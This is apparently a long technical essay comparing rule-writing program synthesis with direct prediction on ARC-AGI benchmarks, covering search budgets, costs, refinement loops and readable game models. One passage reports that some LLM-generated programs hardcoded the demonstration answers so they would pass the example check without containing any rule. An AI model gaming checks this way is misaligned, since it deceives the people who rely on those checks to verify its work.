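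Semenova and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that random outcomes enlarge the set of models that are about equally good. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a complicated model fits chance patterns in the training data and does worse on new cases. The modeller notices this and chooses from simpler models, a larger share of which are about equally good.

Results from broader tests are mixed. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for predictions from tables, ranks methods by Elo rating, the system used in chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point gap means the stronger method should win ten times for every loss. The best method in TabArena's table, a neural network, scored 1,569 and the best linear model scored 919, a gap that implies about 42 wins per loss. On average, the best method on each dataset had an error 30.6% lower than the linear model's.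 Linear models were still well behind in later results on the same benchmark, reported in *TabAbax* (2026).

Averages don't show how much the gap between models varies across datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.782 and the boosted-tree method XGBoost scored 0.815. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476, a decision tree 0.844 and XGBoost 0.942.

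Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, regards linear models as too simple. For example, the risk that someone reoffends falls with age and then levels off, and a straight line can't fit that pattern. She expects optimised decision trees and sparse additive models, which add up one curve per feature, to be enough for most noisy problems. This claim is narrower than the 2018 one, which included logistic regression among the models that often perform about as well as more complex ones.

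*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of additive models, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability. It also compares 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For classification, no method was reliably best, and nothing measured about a dataset predicted which would do best, so somebody who wants a readable model may have to try several. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises earlier work on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which readable models were less accurate than opaque ones, but only by a limited amount.

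Rudin limits her argument to noisy problems, such as lending, bail and much of medicine, where two people with identical records may have different outcomes. She says that neural networks dominate vision and language, where the input determines the answer. For example, two identical images can't differ in whether they show a chair. ARC puzzles aren't noisy either, because each input grid has one right output. They usually have small rules because the people who designed them had small rules in mind. Rudin's argument gives no reason to expect small rules for noise-free tasks that nobody designed.

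### Reading less than the whole rule

When a rule is too long to read, people can read a shorter substitute. The oldest method is to build programs from named routines, as Li and colleagues did when they gave their ARC models a library. After checking `find_bars` once, a person only has to read its name wherever it appears.

Naming a routine saves effort only if the name is accurate. If a faulty `height` returned a bar's distance from the left edge, `keep_tallest` would keep the rightmost bar but still read as a rule about height. Tests or proofs can guard against this, since it is easy to specify what a small routine should do. Specifying this is harder when a system invents its own routines, which may have no clear purpose. Names can also slow readers down. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, people answered more slowly when a list defined its concepts separately.

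Another substitute is a well-chosen example of what the program does. Li, Key and Ellis (2022), in *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis*, had OpenAI's Codex models write 100 candidate programs for each problem, along with many candidate tests. Some tests gave an input and its output, and others stated a relation that should hold between the two. The system ran the programs on the tests, then explained its chosen program by showing the user a test that this program passed and the fewest other programs passed.

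In the bar task, "the output is the same size as the input" would be a poor test, because nearly every candidate passes it. A good test would pair the new input with the grid that has only the 7-coloured bar. `keep_tallest` passes this test and `keep_leftmost` fails it, so a person who knows the intended solution can accept or reject the program without reading code.

Li, Key and Ellis asked 22 people, mostly computer science students, to rate how well such tests showed whether a program was correct. Each person saw eight programs, with the system's top choice of test, its bottom choice and a random one. They rated the top choices higher, but the effect was small (0.14 standard deviations). The ratings don't show whether people judged the programs correctly.

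A more basic limit is that a test can only distinguish a program from the other candidates. If all 100 candidates mishandle ties, a test that shows the error will not stand out from the other tests. The system also checks a stated relation on only a few inputs, so a relation it presents as true of the program may fail on others.

A language model can also read the code for a person. It can look up documentation and recent security warnings, which conventional analysis software can't. But Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, argue that asking for one verdict on a whole program is unreliable. The model may overlook a fact in a long prompt, its answer may not record which claims it had evidence for, and it doesn't return to earlier questions when it discovers something new.

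The proposed procedure breaks the question into small claims about parts of the program. For each claim, the model grades the evidence for and the evidence against as absent, weak or strong. When a grade changes, the procedure re-examines the connected claims. In an invented example, payment software relies on a component whose code nobody can see. A general search finds weak evidence that the component is safe. The model then flags a possible security problem in how the parts fit together, and a narrower search finds strong evidence of a flaw.

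A person can audit such a record one claim at a time. But Mitchell and Wang haven't yet built or tested the system, and the grades are still a language model's judgments. In their proposed scheme, a grade can rise but never fall, so if the model mistakes poor evidence for strong evidence, the error stays in the record until a person notices it.

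## What does it cost to search for an explicit rule?

The simplest way to find a rule is to try every possible one on the demonstrations. Suppose a rule language has b building blocks, such as "find the bars" or "flip the grid", and a rule applies d of them one after another. There are then b^d possible rules. With 100 blocks and five steps, that is 100^5, or ten billion. A computer that tested a million rules a second would need almost three hours to try them all on one puzzle, and more than eleven days if the rule had six steps.

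Blocks usually need settings as well. If each block can act on any of ten colours, a step has 1,000 options instead of 100, and testing every five-step rule would take about 32 years.

A smaller language makes the search shorter. *ARCANA* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-2 with 47 blocks for moving, recolouring and combining objects. These give about 229 million five-step rules before counting the blocks' settings, roughly 1/44 as many as in the larger language. But a small language may be unable to express the right rule. If a language for the bar task had `left_edge` but no `height`, a search could never find `keep_tallest`. It could still find `keep_leftmost`, which passes the example check, so there would be no warning that the language was too small. Adding blocks reduces this risk but makes the search longer, since doubling the number of blocks multiplies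 the number of five-step rules by 32.

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, searched programs written in a hand-made language and solved 39% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. Li and colleagues don't treat that as a fair comparison with their own system, because the designer had looked at those puzzles. They argue that any restricted language will leave out programs that a collection as varied as ARC might need, so they let their network write ordinary Python.

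### How many guesses does a language model need?

There are too many Python programs to test them all, so a language model reads the demonstrations and writes programs that are likely to fit them. The number of programs needed depends on p, the chance that a single program from the model is right for the puzzle. The chance that n programs are all wrong is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of at least one right program, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small.

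Li and colleagues ran their program-writing network with two budgets. The full system wrote up to 20,000 programs per puzzle. A reduced version, made to fit the limits of the ARC contest, wrote a few hundred. (The paper's text gives 336 and its table of results gives 384.) The formula shows how much difference this makes:

| Chance that one program is right | Programs needed for a 95% chance | Chance of success with 384 | Chance of success with 20,000 |
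|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 32% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4% | 86% |

In practice, nobody knows p in advance. After 3,000 failures, p might be 1 in 10,000, or the model might be unable to write the right program at all. We can't tell which from the failures alone, so the system needs a policy for when to give up.

If p varies widely between puzzles, each tenfold increase in the number of programs lets the search solve a new group of puzzles, so the score rises roughly with the logarithm of that number. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes this pattern and reports that, in a search with a fixed 7-billion-parameter model, the score stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle.

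Here is what the two budgets did for Li and colleagues' system on ARC-AGI-1:

| Version and puzzles | Written rules | Direct prediction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, public validation | 38% | 43% | 56.75% |
| Reduced, public validation | 14% | 32.25% | 36.5% |
| Reduced, private test | 4% | 18% | 19% |

The full version needed too much compute to run on the private test. On the validation puzzles, the reduced direct predictor kept three quarters of the full one's score, while the reduced rule-writer kept little more than a third. The two cuts weren't equivalent, because the direct predictor lost its test-time training and considered fewer candidate grids, while the rule-writer wrote at least 98% fewer programs. The full rule-writer wrote about 82,000 more programs than the reduced one for each additional puzzle it solved.

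### Repairing programs that fail

A system can also use its failures in a *refinement loop*, which repeatedly turns a program into a slightly better one using feedback about what went wrong. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop the main theme of work on ARC in 2025.

Suppose a model's first program for the bar task keeps the rightmost bar and gets all three demonstrations wrong. The loop gives the model its program, the grids the program drew and the correct grids, then prompts it for a repair. The model might switch to the tallest bar or to the leftmost. Either program reproduces all three demonstrations, so the loop stops.

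Chollet and colleagues use the term "refinement loop" broadly enough to include test-time training, which refines the network's weights. Only some loops therefore leave a rule that people can read. Two that do are Eric Pang's system, which evolves Python programs and builds a library of reusable routines, and Berman's English-language system.

Pourcel and colleagues measured how much repairing programs helps. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 1% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 with one attempt per puzzle. It solved 5.63% with 6,000 fresh programs per puzzle, and 14.25% when 3,000 of the 6,000 were repairs. The search chose which programs to repair by balancing those that had reproduced the most demonstrations against those it had hardly explored.

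They then trained the model on its own attempts, including the failures. A program that keeps the rightmost bar is wrong for the bar task, but it correctly solves a different task, one with the same input grids and the program's own outputs. Relabelling failures this way gives the model many worked examples without human-written solutions. After several rounds of searching and training, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 36.25%. Pooling the programs from five models of different sizes gave 52%.

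Training used about 5% of the computation, and search used nearly all the rest. The pooled result took 30,000 attempts per puzzle in the final round alone, and Pourcel and colleagues list this heavy use of computation as a limitation. The system stopped working on a puzzle once it had 100 programs that reproduced every demonstration, so most of the search computation went to puzzles that were hard for it or that it couldn't solve.

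The 52% also overstates how often this search finds a rule that passes the example check. The system chose its answers by a weighted vote that included programs that failed some demonstrations, but with less weight. A winning grid may therefore have come only from programs that fail the check.

Chollet and colleagues verified the results of a refinement loop that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, the model alone solved 31% of the puzzles at $0.81 each, and with the loop it solved 54% at about $31 each. Including spending on unsolved puzzles, each correct answer cost about $2.60 without the loop and about $57 with it.

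That was still much cheaper than the previous leader, Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower and more thorough reasoning model. Deep Think had scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). By February 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* listed it at 84.6% for $13.62, so a reasoning model without Poetiq's loop had become both cheaper and more accurate than Poetiq's system.

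### Twelve hours on four processors

The annual ARC contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, gives every entrant the same limited hardware, so entrants have to use models small enough to run on it. In 2025 the hardware was four Nvidia L4 graphics processors for 12 hours, or at most six minutes for each of 120 puzzles.

The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at about $0.20 per puzzle. Its model predicted grids directly, using test-time training and a large amount of artificial training data. NVIDIA, which employs the two team members, says they used a model with 4 billion parameters. The teams in second and third place, with 16.53% and 12.64%, also relied on networks that predict grids.

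Direct prediction can be even cheaper on the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. If the 67 cents covers all 400 public evaluation puzzles, each puzzle cost about a sixth of a cent. The best single model in Pourcel and colleagues' study scored 45.5% on the same puzzles, with 6,000 attempts per puzzle in its last round. Vakde's result is self-reported, and the same method solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

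One experienced team did poorly at writing programs within the contest's limits. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* (Trelis) describes how two people spent three months trying to extend Pourcel and colleagues' method to ARC-AGI-2. Their best score on the semi-private test set was 1.67%, or two puzzles out of 120. It came from one of Pourcel and colleagues' own models, which made 64 programs and 32 repairs per puzzle. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, at least one of the 96 would be right about 9% of the time.

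The team gives several reasons for the low score:

- They had almost no programs of the right difficulty to train on. After paying for thousands of dollars' worth of attempts by stronger commercial models, they had fully correct programs for only 8 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles.
- Repairs never beat simply writing more programs. They estimate that repairs become worthwhile only after hundreds or thousands of fresh attempts, more than their model could produce in 12 hours.
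- Test-time training helped little. A direct predictor can start training on the demonstrations at once, but a program-writer needs programs to train on, and it has to find them first. By then it already has the rare correct program that the training would make more common.
- Between 5% and 20% of the programs had the answers written into them. In the bar task, such a program would store the three output grids and return the one that goes with the input it is given.
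- Some programs ran forever or used up the computer's memory, and the team never fully solved this.

The stored-answer programs pass the example check but contain no rule. A person reading one would quickly see the trick, but reading thousands is impractical. Language models weren't good at spotting them, so the team built a small classifier to give them less weight in the vote.

Trelis also suspects that some transformations, perhaps those with irregular shapes, are easier to describe in words than in Python. One of the two solved an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle by writing code by hand and found it much harder than clicking on cells. Trelis acknowledges that Pang's results are evidence against blaming Python. With xAI's Grok 4, a much stronger model, Pang's Python programs scored in the high 20s on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Berman's English instructions did about as well.

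*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* finds that programs, neural networks and hybrids all scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Trelis's score fell much further. Its model, which scored 1.67% in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, had solved 42.75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with 6,000 attempts each. Harder puzzles lower p, and the contest also allowed fewer attempts, so the two effects multiplied.

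Trelis then switched to the Tiny Recursive Model, a direct predictor, and scored 6.67%, or eight puzzles.

Some evidence suggests that program-writing can do better under such limits. Zhang and colleagues claim 32.5% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.16 per puzzle for their 47-block language, which would beat NVARC. But they reported the score themselves, and their comparison lists a system built on Grok 4 among those run offline on the contest's four processors, which is hard to believe. The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is firmer. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first mid-contest award to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays the games by writing and running Python. But the games have no demonstrations to fit, so the result is little evidence about searching for a rule that reproduces examples.

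The 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest may provide more evidence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of 85% within Kaggle's limits and without internet access. ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December.

### Paying for an answer that people can check

When a system has a fallback, a smaller search budget partly results in fewer answers with rules. In Li and colleagues' full system, written rules solved 38% of the validation puzzles and the combined system solved 56.75%, so about two thirds of the correct answers could have come with a rule. In the reduced version, that share fell to about 38% (14 out of 36.5), and on the private test it was about a fifth (4 out of 19).

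Cutting the search budget lowered the combined score on the validation puzzles from 56.75% to 36.5%, and most of the remaining correct answers no longer came with a rule to check. An operator who cuts the budget therefore also loses safety, and the accuracy figures don't reflect that loss.

The number of programs needed to find a rule also varies from puzzle to puzzle. A 95% chance of finding one takes about 300 programs when p is 1 in 100, and about 30,000 when p is 1 in 10,000. An operator with a fixed budget will tend to get rules for the puzzles where the model's first guesses are good. The hard puzzles, where people may most want to check the answer, are the most likely to go to the fallback.

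### When does a rule pay back its search?

Once a system has found a program, running it on another grid takes a fraction of a second, while a direct predictor runs its whole network again. Let S be the compute used by the search, c the compute for one direct answer and r the compute for running the program once. Including the search, the rule uses less total compute than direct prediction after S / (c − r) uses, or about S / c when r is close to zero.

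Take Poetiq's $31 as a stand-in for the cost of a search. The published prices of three other systems give very different break-even points:

| System that answers directly | Price per answer | Uses needed to recover $31 |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC | $0.20 | 155 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without the loop | $0.81 | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | $13.62 | 3 |

These figures don't account for failed searches or differences in accuracy. If only 54% of searches end in a correct answer, as with Poetiq's loop, the cost per success is about $57, and the break-even point against Gemini 3 Pro rises from 39 uses to 71. The figure for NVARC is probably too low, because once a network has trained on a task's demonstrations, it can answer more inputs for that task without retraining.

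Checking the rule costs money too. If a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends 20 minutes reading it, the total cost of one successful search rises from $31 to $51, and the rule must be used 63 times to break even with Gemini 3 Pro.

An ARC puzzle usually has one or two test inputs, so a search almost never pays for itself. The contest therefore favours direct prediction more than many practical jobs would. A steel mill that used one rule for thousands of slabs would recover the cost of even a much longer search, but a person filling in thirty spreadsheet rows might not. Each change in the task may also require a new search. At ten uses a week, a $31 rule takes about four weeks to work out cheaper than a direct predictor that costs $0.81 per use, so if the task changes every two weeks, the rule will always cost more.

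## Which tasks do direct predictors solve that rule-writing systems miss?

More search helps a rule-writing system only on puzzles for which its network can write the right program. A direct predictor does well on some of the others. About a third of the correct answers from Li and colleagues' full system depended on direct prediction. Direct prediction was better at puzzles about what a shape roughly looks like, while written rules were better at exact calculation and at combining several ideas. How much we would lose by accepting only written rules depends on the reason for this split.

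### Same network, same puzzles, different output

Any two systems will solve somewhat different puzzles, because they usually differ in design and training data. Li and colleagues removed most of those differences by training two copies of their network on the same puzzles, one to write programs and the other to write output grids directly. To make the puzzles, they wrote Python solutions for 100 ARC training tasks, each with a second program that generates new input grids. OpenAI's language models then recombined these programs into new puzzles, writing a description of each puzzle and then its code, which was run to produce the grids.

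The copies still didn't get quite the same information, because the programs included English comments explaining the idea behind each puzzle, and the direct predictor never received those comments.

| Training puzzles | Written rules | Direct prediction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, described by GPT-4o-mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
| 100,000, described by GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |
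| 200,000, described by GPT-4 | 30.50% | 19.25% | 37.50% |
| 400,000, with extra help for the direct predictor | 38.00% | 43.00% | 56.75% |

Using GPT-4 instead of the weaker GPT-4o-mini to describe the puzzles raised the rule-writer's score by 70% and the direct predictor's by 13%, which put the rule-writer ahead.

Much of the direct predictor's 43% in the bottom row came from extra help. It trained on 100,000 examples that the rule-writer did not get, and it used test-time training. It also solved transposed and recoloured copies of each puzzle, reversed those changes in its answers, and favoured the most frequent grid. Without test-time training and the altered copies, it scored 29.125%, well behind the rules. The two systems combined scored 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2% and far below the best person's 97.8%.

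With 100,000 training puzzles, only one of the two systems solved most of the puzzles that were solved at all. In the GPT-4 row, for example, the two systems' scores add up to 34.03% and their combination scored 26.50%, so at most 7.53% of the puzzles were solved by both.

This difference could have been luck, since two networks with different random starting weights also solve different puzzles. Li and colleagues tested that by training many networks of each kind from different starting weights and comparing the puzzles they solved. Networks tended to solve the same puzzles as others of their own kind, but not the same ones as networks of the other kind. So, at least with this network design and training recipe, something about a puzzle makes it suit one method or the other.

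Another group, led by Ekin Akyürek, later combined better test-time training with Li and colleagues' two networks and scored 61.9%. The group's own system scored 47.1% without those networks. Li and colleagues take the drop as a sign that test-time training can't fully replace program-writing, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the 47.1% system lacked both their program-writer and their direct predictor.

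### Wider or taller?

Li and colleagues compared programs with direct prediction on ConceptARC, where each puzzle is about a single idea, such as counting or sameness. Programs did best on counting. Direct prediction did better on judging whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical, or whether it is nearer the top or bottom.

Counting the bars in a grid takes one line of Python, `len(find_bars(grid))`, and the line works as well for nine bars as for two. "More horizontal than vertical" sounds just as simple, but there are several ways to write it:

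```
def by_box(shape):
    return width(shape) > height(shape)

def by_spread(shape):
    return variance(columns(shape)) > variance(rows(shape))
```

The first program compares the sides of the smallest box that holds the shape. The second compares how widely the shape's cells spread across columns and across rows. On a plain bar the two always agree, so demonstrations made of plain bars can't separate them. They disagree about this invented shape:

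```
. . . # . . .
. . . # . . .
. . . # . . .
. . . # . . .
# # # # # # #
# # # # # # #
# # # # # # #
# # # # # # #
```

One shape is 7 cells wide and 8 tall, so `by_box` labels it vertical. The column positions of its cells have a variance of 3.5 and the row positions 3.0, so `by_spread` labels it horizontal. Most people would probably see a wide block with an aerial on top. A programmer could make `by_box` ignore thin parts, but would have to decide what counts as thin, and the next odd shape might need another exception.

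A direct predictor doesn't have to choose a definition. Training adjusts its weights to use whatever mixture of cues gives the right answers, so one cue may be wrong for an odd shape without changing the overall answer. This plausibly explains its advantage, though Li and colleagues measured only the scores. A Python program produced the answers to every training puzzle, so the direct predictor must have learned much of this looser judgement from the outputs of exact code.

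Results on ConceptARC probably overstate the strength of direct prediction. Its puzzles are each built around a single idea, so a rule-writing system has little chance to use its ability to chain several operations in one program. Li and colleagues suggest this as a reason why direct prediction does so well there.

They also sorted the ARC validation puzzles into five groups by how often people solved them. Their models beat people on the hardest fifth but did worse on the easiest. Some puzzles can be solved by a short program but are very hard for people. Others need concepts people have from childhood, which the Python programs used to generate the training set seem to have covered poorly.

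### Exact rules that trained networks miss

On some tasks, rule-writing systems do much better than direct predictors. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) gave learning systems 200 labelled examples of a hidden yes-or-no rule, such as whether a number is prime or whether a string reads the same backwards.

LLM-PV puts some of the examples in a language model's prompt and holds back the rest. The model writes candidate programs, a computer runs each one on the held-back examples, and the method picks the one with the fewest errors. The model gets no feedback on the scores. Testing on held-back examples is stricter than ARC's example check, because a program that only stores the answers from the prompt will fail. Holding examples back is practical when there are 200 of them, but much less so when there are only three.

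On primality, the model began with rules about digits, such as whether the number is odd or what its digits add up to. It then moved on to rules about remainders after division, which fitted the training examples well. Such rules can be badly wrong on larger numbers. For example, "prime if 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it" is right for every number from 11 to 120 but wrongly counts 121 (11 × 11) as prime. Eventually the model wrote out the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method for recognising primes, which matched every label.

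LLM-PV often found the exact rule, and many of its programs also worked on inputs much longer than any in the examples. Neural networks and older statistical methods trained on the same examples often fitted them but failed on new or longer inputs.

Singhal and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for part of this, based on *parity*. Suppose each input is a row of 100 bits, and the answer depends on whether ten secret positions contain an odd number of ones. A program for this is very short once the positions are known. But a guess with nine of the ten positions right agrees with the true rule on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a guess with none right. Networks are trained through small improvements, and here accuracy doesn't improve until all ten positions are right.

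A simplified form of network training, which adjusts one weight at a time using gradients of limited precision, provably needs a number of fresh examples that grows at least with the square root of the number of possible secrets. If the secret is a choice of ten positions from 100, there are about 17 trillion possibilities, and the square root of that is about 4 million. More precise gradients lower the requirement. A search through the possible rules would need few examples but might have to test trillions of candidates.

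Short programs need few examples because there aren't many of them to confuse. If a shortest-first search finds a program of L characters, drawn from an alphabet of A characters, that fits m random examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate is at most

```
(L × ln A + ln(2L² / δ)) / m
```

For a 20-character program, a 128-character alphabet and 95% confidence, the limit on the error rate is about 5% with 2,000 examples and 53% with 200. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain success with 200 examples, which must also depend on the language model's background knowledge. A model that had not been trained on text about Miller–Rabin would be unlikely to propose it.

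This makes the comparison less even than Li and colleagues', where both systems started from the same network. A network that Singhal and colleagues trained from scratch had no prior information about prime numbers. A fairer comparison is with a pretrained language model that is given the examples and predicts new labels directly, but they report that this approach wasn't reliable on new inputs either.

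### Why exact steps combine

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why rules do well on puzzles with several steps. An approximate step passes its error to the next step, which may enlarge it, while an exact step has no error to pass on.

Suppose step k of a computation introduces an error of at most ε_k, and step j multiplies any error it receives by at most L_j. After n steps, the total error is at most the sum of every ε_k, each multiplied by the L values of all the later steps. For 20 steps that each introduce an error of at most 0.0001, this limit is 0.002 if no step enlarges the errors it receives, and about 105 if each step doubles them. If every step is exact, the total error is zero for any number of steps.

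Each cell in a grid puzzle has one of ten colours, so a small error inside a network matters only if it makes the network pick the wrong colour. If a direct predictor had a 95% chance of handling each of five steps correctly, it would get the whole chain right about 77% of the time. A language model that writes a five-step program also has to make five correct choices, and it may do no better on a single try. But it can write many programs, and checking them against the puzzle's examples removes most of the bad ones.

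Rocha and colleagues say that their account predicts Li and colleagues' result. That result had been public for about two years when they wrote, so it fits their account but doesn't test it. They admit that they haven't proved the account, and they don't claim that rules alone are enough. They say that one result that would refute the account is a trained approximation that stayed exactly right on new kinds of input chosen to break it. They exclude the simple piecewise-linear functions that common networks can represent exactly.

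### Reasoning models since then

Li and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter networks on puzzles that the best systems now mostly solve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 by February 2026.

A score alone doesn't show which kind of method solved which puzzle, but one ARC-AGI-2 system provides better evidence. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the independent researcher Johan Land describes a program that collects up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Eight candidates come from models that read the puzzle as text and write a grid, ten from models that see it as a picture, and eleven from models that write code. The system scored 72.9%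 in ARC Prize's verified test, at $38.99 per puzzle, compared with 54.2% for the best single model at the time.

In Land's own run over the public puzzles, at least six of the 167 test inputs had a correct candidate only because of the pictures. On another puzzle, code did best. Even with the strongest models of late 2025, the candidates with a program attached missed some answers that others found. This comparison is looser than Li and colleagues' because the picture-based candidates differed in the kind of input as well as the kind of output. Land got better results from slightly distorted pictures than from perfect ones, and suspects that models treat a perfect picture as a table of numbers and reason cell by cell.

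Three runs of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind every candidate and chose the two answers to submit. This solved seven more test inputs than a majority vote would have. The runs could also write a grid that was not among the candidates. Land notes that such a grid isn't checked by running a program, so it may contain simple mistakes.

Very little is known about how a single reasoning model reaches its answer, since neither ARC Prize's guess about o3 nor the rules that models output with their grids are enough to determine it. Such a model may work as a rule-writer, as a direct predictor, or as either one depending on the puzzle.

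The ARC-AGI-3 games provide a little more evidence because the model's moves are visible. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) cites an analysis of frontier models' play by Gregory Kamradt of ARC Prize. Models sometimes correctly identified what a move did but still misunderstood the game or mistook it for a familiar one. They could also finish a level without learning anything that helped on the next.

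Scores on ARC-AGI-3 measure efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, a player gets 100 × (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115, where h is the human baseline number of moves and a is the number the player used. A player who uses twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25. Later levels count for more, and the score for a game cannot exceed 100.

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50% in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same day, as the ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

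A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to a model and carries out the model's moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so ARC Prize uses that score for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. The 37-point difference therefore comes from the harness and how it handles the record of play. Neither score measures whether Astra worked out explicit rules for the games.

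### Agents that write the game down

In Tycho, a system by Lehmann and colleagues, an AI agent playing a game can have explicit rules in the form of a Python model of the game. The model must have four functions, which set up a level's state from its first picture, work out how a move changes the state, draw the result, and determine whether the level is won, lost or still going. The software replays the recorded moves through the model and compares the pictures it draws with the real ones. It can then search the model for a winning sequence of moves without using any real moves.

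In a game, as in a puzzle, rules can fit everything seen so far and still be wrong. In one game, a bar of 64 cells shows how many moves are left, rounded to a whole cell. If the bar drops to 63 after one move, the starting allowance could be anywhere from 43 to 127 moves. If it drops to 61 after the next move, the range narrows to 43 to 51. A program that assumed 51 would match both readings but might plan up to eight moves too many.

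Using Claude Opus 4.8, Lehmann and colleagues compared four ways of playing the 25 public games, with matched computing budgets:

- The agent reasons directly, with no model of the game.
- The agent writes and maintains its own model.
- The agent can ask a second agent to build or repair a model.
- The software orders a repair automatically whenever the model disagrees with the record, and at the start of each new level.

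Producing a model on request scored highest, at 88.49, ahead of direct reasoning. Each method had only one run, so chance could account for some of the ranking. Automatic repair scored 83.07, even though its models matched the recorded moves much more accurately. A program can reproduce every picture in a game and still be wrong about how to win, and an accurate program helps only if consulting it improves the next move.

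Lehmann and colleagues then ran the on-request version with newer models. It completed all 183 levels and scored 100.00 with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. With Opus 5, it took 6,641 moves, 61% fewer than the sum of the human baselines.

| System | Model | Is an executable game model required? | Score on the public games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho, model on request | Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 88.49 |
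| Tycho, automatic repair | Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 83.07 |
| OPINE-World | Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 78.4 |
| PRO-LONG | Claude Fable 5 | No | 94.6 |
| Tycho, model on request | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 100.00 |
| Tycho, model on request | Claude Opus 5 | No | 100.00 |

The scores for OPINE-World and PRO-LONG come from Lehmann and colleagues. PRO-LONG gives the agent a searchable log of everything that has happened and has no other requirements, though its agents sometimes wrote programs for the game anyway. It used a different model from the other systems, so its 94.6 can't be compared directly with the scores for Opus 4.8, but it shows that an agent can play these games very well without being required to write down the rules. Lehmann and colleagues also describe a study by Rodionov in which checking a game model against the record gave the best scores in all four comparisons. That method used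 the most computing, and simply requiring agents to produce a program didn't always help.

The perfect scores come from public games, and Lehmann and colleagues used five of the 25 public games to develop their system. ARC Prize verified a score of 30.16% for the same model, Opus 5, on games that ARC Prize keeps private. Both the games and the software differed, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure how much writing a program helps.

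In Tycho, too, the agent rather than the program chooses every move. The software shows the agent the next move of a saved plan only while the game matches the program's predictions. People can read and test the program, but the decisions still come from a network that may ignore it.

### Tasks, training data or search?

Michael Hodel has written programs by hand that solve every public ARC training puzzle, as Li and colleagues note. The validation puzzles are harder, but LeGris and colleagues started from correct programs when they modelled people's mistakes on the public puzzles of both sets. So when a rule-writing system fails on one of these puzzles, it has failed to find a correct program that exists.

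Outside ARC the answer may be different, because few other tasks have a designer's rule to find, and even Rudin accepts neural networks for vision and language. The shape with the aerial is a small example of the same difficulty. A puzzle's designer has some definition of "horizontal" in mind, but in ordinary use the word has no exact boundary for a program to find.

Training data explains a good part of the gap on ARC. Better puzzle descriptions were enough to put the rule-writer ahead of the direct predictor. Li and colleagues also note that, in theory, unlimited training should make the two methods converge, because the networks behind them can approximate any function. In practice, the parity result suggests that this may take millions of examples. Their control with different starting weights doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the training data, because every copy trained on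 puzzles from the same recipe.

The rule-writer does much worse with a smaller search budget, which suggests that search effort matters too. In one place, Li and colleagues expect smarter program search to help a lot, but in another they say that neither it nor more training data for direct predictors is likely to be fruitful. The second remark is about solving all the puzzles with just one of the methods, and there they favor combining the two.

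On ARC, the gap seems to come mostly from the difficulty of finding programs, which depends on both training and search. In everyday perception, it probably comes from the tasks themselves.

Accepting only written rules has different consequences in the two cases. Where a program exists but is hard to find, the loss should shrink as models get better at writing code. Li and colleagues' system would have given up a third of its correct answers in 2024, but that figure is weak evidence about the effect of adopting the policy now. The operator can also run more search, or add training examples in the areas where the rule-writer is weak.

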